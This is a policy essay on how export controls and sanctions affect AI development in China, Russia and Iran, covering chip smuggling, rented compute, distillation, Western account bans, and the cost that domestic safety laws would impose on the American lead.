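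IFP made the simplifying assumption that China smuggles 4 per cent of American chip output. In 2026 that would be about 276,000 B300-equivalents, well above the 167,000 that IFP expected China to make for itself, and more than 60 per cent of the country's new chips. But a later IFP forecast, reported in NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, attributes only 7 per cent of China's advanced compute at the end of 2027 to smuggling and nearly a third to renting abroad. The two figures need not conflict, because the first covers chips added in a year and the second seems to cover everything China can use. Even so, IFP has given smuggling very different weights within about a year, and anyone who quotes one figure should know about the other.

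Rented chips are the largest unknown. Cloud companies may know how much computing time they sell to Chinese customers, but they don't publish it. Anthropic, citing the *Financial Times*, says Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. A forecast of the November rule's effect on Nvidia also suggests how large the rental market might be. The investment bank Jefferies expected the company to lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Some of that loss may come from customers in Malaysia or Singapore who have no connection to China but now need licences. If Chinese tenants account for even half of it, renting was a far bigger business than the licensed sales that Washington and Beijing argued about for a year.

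### The forecasts for 2026 and what happened

In October 2025, IFP published scenarios for how much new compute each country would acquire in 2026. At the time, the US government was considering allowing sales to China of the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the processing power of the B300 at about half the price.

| Scenario for 2026 | New compute, United States to China |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
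| No exports, 4 per cent of American output smuggled | 11 or 12 to 1 |
| B30A sales, with China buying 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output | 4 to 1 |
| The most aggressive sales by all American chip companies | 1 to 1.1 |

IFP assigns American buyers three-quarters of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or 5.17 million, and divides by China's 167,000 to get a ratio of 31 to 1. Adding 276,000 smuggled chips to China's total lowers the ratio to about 11.7, or 11.2 if those chips come out of other customers' supply. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a widely read Astral Codex Ten blog post, rounds this to 10 to 1. In a later analysis of H200 sales, IFP started from an American advantage of between 21 and 49 to 1, depending on how Blackwell's performance is measured, and found that unrestricted sales could cut it to between 6.7 and 1.2 to 1. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes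 of H200 Exports to China* concluded that selling China 890,000 H200s, the most it thought American rules allowed, would raise the country's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026.

Washington never approved the B30A, and Beijing kept most of the H200s out, so the year looks most like the row with smuggling and no exports. IFP had predicted that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips would be short-lived or would narrow, because domestic supply could not meet demand, but a year later 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. A B300 has almost four times the processing power of an H200, so these were equivalent to about 150,000 B300s, and letting them in would have lowered IFP's ratio from 11 to about 8.

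IFP also counts a chip that an American company rents to Alibaba in the American total. If renting supplies close to a third of China's compute, its ratios overstate the gap between the compute that American and Chinese developers can use. Later evidence supports IFP's warning that chips sold to China might come out of other customers' supply. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that the new rule would not reduce total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

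### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index of capability. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months. People often use the open-model figure to represent China's lag, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, but it also includes Meta's models and leaves out closed Chinese models. Anthropic says only that American systems are "at least several months ahead" and that such estimates are uncertain.

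All of these comparisons cover only models that the public can test. An American company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so the lag behind the best American model may be longer than they show. Averages also hide large gaps in particular skills. After Anthropic announced Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws, one Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores of those that do it most.

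Still, seven months is a shorter lag than the chip counts would suggest. If, for illustration, the compute behind the best models grows fourfold each year, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute is log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years, behind. Astral Codex Ten also puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years. At the same growth rate, a seven-month lag implies that the leader has only 2.2 times as much compute.

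Several things could explain the difference. National compute totals are a poor guide to the size of the largest training run, since American compute is spread across several rival developers and a huge number of paying customers, while a Chinese company can put most of its chips into one model. Research ideas also cross borders within months. Chinese companies fill part of the gap by renting chips and copying from American models. Stricter enforcement could cut off rented chips and might make copying harder, but it would have little effect on published research or on how a Chinese company divides its own chips.

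### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer the same way. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that distills another company's model avoids much of the expensive work of preparing training data.

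Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. The White House has issued a memorandum on the practice. In September 2026, Anthropic also said that Moonshot AI had routed nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passed the answers off as its own, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Relaying a customer's question to another company's model is not distillation, but it would give Moonshot answers it could train on.

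Outsiders can't easily check these accusations, because the accusers hold the account records and compete with the accused. Anthropic does cite some Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese developers depend, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves companies from building their own data pipelines. Beijing calls the American claims groundless and accuses Washington of a "double standard". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar point in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, noting that Anthropic recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether distillation happened or how much it helped. Distillation may well be common and still save Chinese developers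 only a few weeks. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how many months it saves them.

Preventing distillation by law is hard. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which implies that current law is unclear. Users can also hide their location. Merchants on the Chinese shopping site Taobao sell ready-made Claude accounts and relay queries through servers abroad, so their buyers look like ordinary foreign customers to Anthropic. A court order would be hard to enforce against a company with no American assets, and the Trump administration has so far not imposed sanctions or Entity List designations over distillation. A broad law could also hurt Americans. Ding cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that Anthropic's sweeping language could damage the domestic AI industry.

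Chinese regulators may end up helping Western model controls by restricting the relay services, which they dislike because the services send Chinese users' data abroad. A Shanghai lawyer quoted by NDTV expects targeted crackdowns. Anthropic adds that chip controls also limit distillation, since a developer needs a good deal of compute to train on the outputs it has copied.

### Weak enforcement or weak controls

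Supporters of the controls say they constrain Chinese developers wherever governments enforce them, and their best evidence comes from Chinese sources. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese developers call the shortage of compute a chief constraint and blame export controls for it, and one called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want chips have a motive to say this, but so do Chinese officials who call the controls futile, because they would like Washington to drop them. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China was short of "key core technologies", as Chhabra reminded the Senate.

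Investors seem to agree with the executives. The day after BIS published its November rule, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell more than 6 per cent, NDTV Profit reports. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose as much as 9 per cent. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chip factories, which is what each side in the debate has been saying.

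Enforcement is weak. BIS has about $50 million a year to stop chip smuggling, according to Astral Codex Ten, which is less than the price of a couple of thousand high-end chips. The November rule also has gaps. Its threshold of about 750 H100s applies to one data centre, or to several that share computing work, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts from many unconnected suppliers, although such scattered chips would be a poor substitute for a single cluster in training a frontier model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that enforcement would mean monitoring data centres across several countries, and that any success would be "a matter of degrees".

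If Washington enforces the rule, it would provide a rough test of whether rented chips have been keeping Chinese developers close. If they have, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If the lag stays at several months, either Chinese developers are still getting the chips or compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

### Self-sufficiency

Opponents of the controls reply that the shortage of American chips has greatly helped Huawei. Ding warns that controls may speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry and shift supply chains in ways that protect China from future controls. Washington would then have lost its leverage in exchange for a temporary advantage.

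Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls, and that domestic production still falls far short. Astral Codex Ten also argues that America's willingness to sell a technology has never stopped China from trying to build its own version, and that a government that directs its economy can buy Nvidia's chips and subsidise Huawei at the same time.

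The H200 episode mostly supports this answer, since Beijing protected its chipmakers even when Washington was willing to sell. But it doesn't show how Beijing would have behaved without the controls. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to put up with Huawei's software when it could order from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei captive customers, and the H20 reversal gave Beijing a good argument for keeping them with Huawei. China would probably have sought self-sufficiency anyway, and the controls probably made it more urgent. How many years this urgency saves China depends mainly on progress in memory and lithography, where money alone has not yet been enough.

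A related claim is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Astral Codex Ten replies that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones for the compute they use. It adds that the same reasoning would support much stricter safety rules in America to strengthen its developers, a conclusion that people who believe the claim tend to reject.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China, too, supplies materials it could withhold. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates cited by The Straits Times. It also dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and drones.

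In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, apparently in direct retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened those restrictions in October. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) places the April measures in the dispute over Trump's tariffs, so chip policy does not explain the whole rare-earth crisis. Pressure from these restrictions led Trump to retreat from three-digit tariffs and his administration to drop a proposed rule that would have put far more Chinese companies under American sanctions. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in October 2025.

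According to NDTV Profit, a tacit bargain then sustained the truce, in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions and Beijing kept exporting the minerals. The pause in new Entity List entries from October 2025 to July 2026 fits that account. On this evidence, retaliation discouraged new American controls for about a year but did not remove existing ones.

In Beijing's view, the November rule then broke the bargain. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). But a week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needs to preserve its relationship with Trump, because reimposing the rare-earth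 controls would wreck the truce. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the extension leaves in place China's general licensing system and its ban on sales to the American military. Beijing can therefore resume the pressure at any time.

The argument about lost leverage also applies to China. Each time Beijing withholds minerals, it gives Americans a reason to mine and refine their own. Trump says the United States will have everything it needs in ten months, which is optimistic because opening a mine usually takes years. By restricting exports, each government reduces the other's dependence on it. Both might later regret losing that leverage, and it is not obvious which will run out of it first.

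### Anthropic and Ding on the same facts

*2028* presents two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the loopholes that allow chip smuggling, chip rental and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, the loopholes stay open, and China is close behind or level. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policies it recommends in the paper, though that doesn't make its chip figures wrong.

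Ding criticises seven of the paper's assumptions but does not dispute that the controls have left China with less compute. His main objection concerns timing. He notes that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. Ding's research found that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have helped it do so with little benefit to the countries that imposed them. If Anthropic is right about 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will hardly matter.

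That disagreement matters more than any dispute over smuggling figures. Someone who expects decisive AI within two years can accept everything Ding says about self-sufficiency and still want tighter controls. Ding allows that AI might be different if it speeds up its own development, but he doubts it. He points to the many practical adjustments OpenAI had to make when a small team tried to build a product with code written entirely by AI. Evidence since he wrote has made fast progress in capabilities look more plausible, but it bears less on how fast armies and factories will adopt them, which was his stronger point.

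Anthropic and Ding also disagree about how the controls affect cooperation. Anthropic thinks talks on safety go best when America has a large advantage. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will undermine those talks, particularly if governments later want to use the chips to verify an agreement, and he complains that Anthropic does not acknowledge this drawback. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that if Washington wants China's cooperation on AI, Beijing would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and Entity List designations.

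## What sanctions have done to AI development in Russia and Iran

Chinese developers got around the chip controls partly by using Huawei's chips and by renting or smuggling American ones. Russia has no equivalent of Huawei and far less money to rent or smuggle chips, and Iran is poorer still. Sanctions could stop both countries from building advanced models, and could also stop them from using models built elsewhere.

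### Russian compute

The main Russian developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, best known for its search engine. Bryanski's *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* reports that Russia's supercomputers date from before the war in Ukraine and use older Nvidia chips. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, and Taiwan and South Korea soon did the same. By 2024, Russia's imports of AI chips had fallen 84 per cent from their pre-war level, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of trade data carried in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 per cent of these imports, up from 22 per cent in 2021. Smugglers don't always declare what they ship, so the real fall may have been smaller.

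Smuggling seems to have become harder since then. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. CNews got the figures through Oberon, a supplier that is looking for other sources of servers and has a reason to stress the shortage. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) gives the same numbers, citing Novaya Gazeta, but both reports may rely on a single estimate.

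China has not relieved Russia's chip shortage. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went there in May 2026 to ask for its best chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* explains that Sber would be competing with ByteDance, which alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's latest processor. American controls on China therefore probably hurt Russia too, because they leave Chinese companies wanting every chip Huawei can make.

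Russia cannot make such chips itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the best Russian-designed processors until 2022, and when it stopped, more than 300,000 finished or half-finished ones were stuck in Taiwan. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, Chinese manufacturers have been unwilling to take over the work because they fear American secondary sanctions. Russian chipmakers hope to reach 28-nanometre production by 2030, or 65-nanometre according to Tom's Hardware, while American chipmakers are already moving to 2 nanometres.

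Sanctions are only one of the problems facing AI development in Russia. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that two Ukrainian drone attacks in October 2026 knocked out 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, with repairs taking up to six months. The Moscow region, where the power grid is close to its limit, will add 66 megawatts of data centres this year instead of the 199 planned. Russian officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. bne IntelliNews estimates that all Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, which is less than 1 per cent of what four American companies plan to invest this year.

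In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that the deeper cause is political. Investors in Russia can't rely on courts to protect their property, and no global company wants Russian state agencies to see its customers' data. He points to Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands and which has since signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power. If Kiselev is right, lifting the sanctions would bring back the chips but not the people or the investment.

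Kazakhstan may offer a way round the shortage. Putin has signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree, and Kazakhstan's president has told him that Sber and Yandex are welcome there. In October a Kazakh bank, Freedom Holding, said it was ordering up to 300 servers of Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips to a server, that is up to 2,400 chips, or roughly twelve times the computing power that triggers a licence requirement under the November rule on remote access. Nobody has reported that Freedom plans to rent them to Russians, and its founder has renounced his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties there. The case still shows why a rule aimed mainly at China also matters for Russia.

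### Russian models

In September 2026 Gref said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which he put another six months behind American ones (Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*). He blamed the shortage of compute and expected the gap to last. Being only a year behind the United States would be remarkable for a country with so few chips, and other evidence is less favorable. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one.

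Part of the explanation is that many Russian models began as Chinese ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five for the report that bne IntelliNews cites, and found that all except Sber's GigaChat were built on Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Yandex admits in its documentation that it started its Alice AI model from Qwen's published parameters instead of random numbers, and says this made a full training cycle roughly ten times faster. T-Bank, another Russian developer, says that building on existing models saves up to 90 per cent of the cost. Gref's six months may therefore partly reflect how long a Russian company takes to adapt the latest Chinese release.

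Sources disagree about GigaChat's origins. The Russia Program says that Sber's models, too, are reportedly based on Chinese ones, while Novaya Gazeta describes GigaChat as Sber's own work, inspired by the design of China's DeepSeek V3. The newspaper also found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, cites GigaChat and YandexGPT as evidence that "sanctions bring self-reliance". That is plausible for GigaChat, but less so for Yandex, which depends on Alibaba's parameters.

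Russian customers are also using foreign models directly. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed only 54 per cent of the text on its business platform, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek processed 21.2 per cent and 13.5 per cent, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, processed 7.5 per cent. On the cloud service of the phone company MTS, use of Chinese models in those six months was 11 times higher than in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026).

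Russian government bodies also plan to use foreign AI models. RB.ru's *Российские ведомства планируют использовать для работы зарубежный ИИ* describes a Forbes review of 55 government bodies' digital plans. Forty had not chosen a model, and Qwen was the most popular foreign model among the rest. The culture ministry planned to use a model from Meta to search for museum objects by image. Several agencies called the foreign models temporary or said they had named them only as examples.

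None of these users needs permission from Alibaba or OpenAI, and Washington cannot recall GPT-OSS as it recalled Fable 5. Developers who release an open-weight model are therefore also deciding what Russia and Iran can use, and they cannot reverse that decision.

### AI in the war against Ukraine

A drone needs very little compute to recognise a vehicle or to navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals, because it can run a small model on a single cheap module. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said it had found one such module, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could pick out targets by itself. Companies all over the world buy these modules for robots and cameras, and dozens fit in a suitcase, so they are far easier to smuggle than a cluster of thousands of data-centre chips.

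Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, concludes that Russia is several years behind in developing AI but has still fielded weapons that use it, and that it adapts smuggled Western parts on an industrial scale. How well these weapons work is much less certain. Most of the detail comes from Ukrainian intelligence or Russian manufacturers, neither of which is neutral, and there appears to be no independent count of how often drones that use AI hit their targets.

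Russian agencies' AI projects also fail for reasons unrelated to chips. Leaked documents show that the FSB, the domestic security service, planned an AI assistant that would combine media monitoring with its closed databases. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that the contractor never delivered a working system.

### Iran

There is much less evidence on Iran. In 2024 the government adopted a national plan to make the country one of the world's top ten in AI. In March 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology, and said it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. Neither is evidence of how many chips Iran has.

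The effect of sanctions is also harder to assess in Iran because there is no recent period without them to compare with. Russian companies could buy Nvidia's chips legally until 2022, but the United States has had a broad trade embargo on Iran since 1995, long before anyone trained a large language model. Iranian buyers have always had to go through middlemen. They presumably get few of the best chips, since Russia, with more money, now struggles to import any. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of Iran's compute before the fighting of 2025 and 2026, or of how much the fighting destroyed. The Iranian government also disrupted AI development when it cut off most international internet access for days during the June 2025 war with Israel, leaving the country's developers without their foreign tools.

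Kiselev writes that sanctions helped to create a local tech industry in Iran in the 2010s by keeping foreign competitors away while Iranians built their own versions of Amazon and Uber. Domestic politics then ruined the industry, as members of the elite seized the businesses and many entrepreneurs gave up.

Iran's documented uses of AI require little compute. In 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the authorities used drones and facial recognition to catch women who broke the compulsory hijab rules. Tiandy, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2022, has sold surveillance equipment to the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime. There is less evidence that Iranian weapons use AI. The basic Shahed-136 drone, which Russia has used widely against Ukraine, flies to coordinates set before launch and needs no AI. Iranian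 commanders have said that some newer missiles and drones use AI, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

### Accounts with Western providers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in Russia or Iran, but Russians use them anyway. GPTunneL, a Russian company that resells access, estimates the trade it calls legal at 700 million roubles a month (Vedomosti's *Серый доступ к зарубежным ИИ-моделям оценили в 100–150 млн рублей в месяц* (2026)). About 50 unofficial sellers, most of which appeared in 2026, take another 100 million to 150 million roubles, bringing the total to about $10 million a month. "Legal" here means that the reseller buys through a foreign company and pays Russian tax, not that the model's developer allows the sale. GPTunneL, which competes with the unofficial sellers and has an interest in making them look bad, says that some of them pass off other models, including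 the Chinese model Kimi, as Claude or GPT. Some customers who think they are evading the American bans may therefore be using Chinese AI.

Providers have closed accounts since at least February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down those of hackers linked to several governments. One group, from Russian military intelligence, had researched satellite and radar technology. Another, linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked for help with code and phishing emails. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google said that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state-backed hackers it tracked. Russian groups used it much less, and Google suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms where providers could monitor them.

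By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that were misusing its models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company said such users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining new offensive abilities. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that was writing comments for accounts posing as people in other countries. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes operators who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and used it to promote a fake research institute. The campaign's typical posts got few views. All these cases come from the providers' own investigations, so they include only users who were careless enough to be detected.

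Anthropic has gone furthest in blocking ordinary users. Inc. Russia reports that on 1 October 2026 the company began closing large numbers of Russian accounts, including those of a Yandex manager and a product director at Sber. Staff at Russia's two leading AI companies evidently relied on a competitor's product. The bans were both too weak and too broad. One employer told Kommersant that a blocked employee had opened a new account (*Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*). A Russian living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, said he lost his account straight after showing his passport (The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*). Anthropic has not publicly explained the closures.

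Some people also get access for military or propaganda purposes. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports that Yemen's Houthi rebels, whom Iran supports, used Claude in work on missiles. It also reports that Anthropic found Claude had been used in a pro-Russian propaganda effort in the Central African Republic. The account is brief and second-hand, with no detail on how much the Houthis gained.

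A ban can't stop people from using a model they run on their own hardware. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister, OpenAI found signs that the operators had gone ahead without it. Russian and Iranian operators can also download Chinese models. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how much better the closed model is than the open ones. The difference hardly matters for writing social media comments, but it may matter a great deal for finding software flaws, at least until someone publishes an equally good open model, which has recently taken months rather than years.

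Russian developers take the threat seriously. Alexander Krainov, head of AI development at Yandex, said a hard border between those who can use the best systems and those who can't would be "the harshest risk" (ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*).

### The embargo on Soviet computers

The West has tried to deny Moscow computers before. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept the more powerful Western machines from the Soviet bloc. In the late 1960s, Soviet leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360. The first copies came out in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

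In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller blames much of the Soviet lag in chips on the copying strategy, since a country that copies is always behind by the time it takes to copy. Soviet factories also struggled to match Western precision and purity. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters shows that plans for a national computer network failed because ministries fought over them, which had little to do with CoCom. Because the embargo and the Soviet system both held back computing, historians can't say exactly how many years the embargo added. Kiselev's account of modern Russia also makes it hard to separate the effects of sanctions from those of domestic problems.

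A good deal of restricted Western technology still reached the Soviet Union. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer on their way there, and Soviet engineers later built their own versions. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets equipment for shaping quieter submarine propellers. These leaks did not give the Soviet Union a competitive computer industry, but the country still built missiles and submarines that NATO feared, much as Russia now builds drones without a frontier model.

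The comparison with CoCom fails in one important respect, which is that AI models are easy to copy. A Soviet institute that obtained a VAX had one computer and needed years of engineering and a factory to make more, whereas a Russian company that downloads Qwen can make as many copies as it has chips to run. Denying hardware still works roughly as it did under CoCom, but the Soviet Union had no foreign company publishing its best designs in a form that anyone could use the same day.

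### What a stricter safety law would change

In Russia, sanctions have severely constrained the training of large models and made it expensive to serve them to many users. They have had little effect on Russia's ability to adapt Chinese models, write propaganda or put small chips in drones. Sanctions probably constrain training even more in Iran, but Iran still uses Chinese equipment for surveillance and chatbots developed by others for phishing.

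A Western law requiring developers to test models and report incidents would change almost none of this. It would not give Sber more chips, and a delay of a few weeks in an Anthropic or OpenAI release would not let either country overtake the United States. If anything, slower Western releases would leave Russian and Iranian users with less to borrow. Premise 3 of the objection, that rules would make the West lose its lead, is therefore very weak for these two states. They could still gain indirectly if Western rules helped China pull ahead and Chinese companies kept publishing their models.

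Two kinds of safety rule could constrain Russia and Iran a little. One is a duty to verify customers, which would require every American provider to make the kind of checks Anthropic has begun to make, and would make it harder for resellers to operate. The effect might be noticeable in Russia, because many professionals there pay for Western models. In Iran it would mainly hinder the hackers whom Google found using Gemini, though the more careful ones would switch to models they can run themselves.

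Limits on publishing the parameters of dangerous models would deny Russia and Iran a capability they could not regain by opening another account. But on Yandex's platform, the two Chinese model families process more than four times as much text as OpenAI's open model does. Unless Chinese developers accepted similar limits, Russian and Iranian users could turn to Chinese models for most of what an American law withheld.

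## How much lead domestic rules would cost, and what the lead is worth

Because Russia and Iran are so far behind, premise 3 is in practice about China, as is premise 4, that losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent. Epoch AI puts the lead at about seven months, and IFP, in its recommendations on automated AI research, puts it at about eight. A rule that delayed development by a week would leave most of that lead intact, but one that delayed it by a year might eliminate the lead.

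### Rules from cheap to expensive

| Rule | What the developer has to do | Probable cost in lead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Publish a safety policy, report serious incidents, leave whistleblowers alone | Almost nothing |
| Outside testing | Pay evaluators, give them access, wait for results | Days if work on the next model continues, weeks if it has to stop |
| Security duties | Guard the model's parameters and restrict who can reach them | Some slower work, but a lower risk of theft |
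| Limits on training | Hold a new model back from research, or stop at a capability threshold | Weeks or months each time the limit applies |
| Full pause | Stop training more capable models | The whole lead, if the pause lasts long enough |

The laws now on the books in California, New York and the EU consist mostly of duties from the first three rows.

Some rules that have little to do with AI safety could reduce the lead much more than safety laws would. IFP reports that New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres, fourteen states are considering moratoria and several senators have proposed national ones. Developers can run safety tests alongside their other work, but a moratorium blocks the construction of data centres they could use to train models. People who oppose safety laws because of China therefore have more reason to oppose these restrictions.

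### Alexander's 1 to 2 per cent

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has made the best-known estimate of what safety laws cost. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, and took testing for dangerous abilities as the main expense. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million respectively. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work itself, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. On those figures, testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

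People who work at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and location checks on chips, which he expected to be demanded next. If America can afford a training run ten times as large as China's, a 2 per cent increase in its costs reduces the ratio to 10/1.02, or about 9.8.

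If the compute behind the best models grows fourfold each year, a developer makes up a 2 per cent shortfall in about five days. IFP's figures imply a delay of a day or two, because it thinks that raising America's compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold would add only "several months" to the lead.

The tenfold starting point hardly matters, because a 2 per cent cost reduces any ratio by the same proportion. If America's advantage is 5 to 1, as Epoch AI estimated, it falls to 4.9 to 1. The price of the training run matters more, and Alexander was guessing at the cost of a model that did not yet exist. If the run cost $2.5 billion, the same $25 million of tests would be 1 per cent of that, and the insiders' multiplier would raise the share to 10 per cent, for a loss of 25 days.

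Alexander also considers a critic who says that his estimate is ten times too low and that there will be ten such rules. Together, the rules would double the cost of training and halve the American advantage. At fourfold annual growth, that is a loss of six months, or nearly the whole lead. So small burdens could add up to a serious one, but only if the critic is right on both points.

### Delay and deployment

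The estimate's weak point is that it expresses delay as money. A 1 per cent rise in cost is equivalent to less than three days' delay, so a rule that holds up training for some weeks has a much larger effect than Alexander allows for. Anthropic, for example, has postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and other journalists reported. At fourfold growth, a six-week delay is equivalent to a 17 per cent rise in costs.

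Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and said American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. The delay probably shortened the American lead by less than that, since Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research and other American companies have not stopped. No law required the delay, but a law that made every American developer wait in the same way would shorten the country's lead by something like six weeks.

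Caution can also slow the use of models. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The pause leaves American businesses with older models, though it doesn't make the company's best model any worse. Alexander thinks applications are the part of the contest that China is most likely to win. He says Chinese planners accept being a year or two behind in models and hope to put weaker ones into factories, robots and drones sooner.

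Alexander therefore worries more about laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in their decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and offer appeals to the people affected. A company that spends billions on training can absorb the fixed cost of testing, but a small firm facing that paperwork may decide not to use AI at all. He doesn't estimate this cost, which would be hard to do. His figure of 1 to 2 per cent is reasonable for the safety bills he examined, but we can infer very little from it about AI regulation in general.

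### Catch-up time

A limit on training needs a different kind of estimate, because the follower keeps advancing while the leader waits. The economist Li Gan (2026) models this with three quantities in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

- *a* is the follower's own research speed, or how much capability it gains each month by its own work.
- *G* is the gap in capability when the leader halts.
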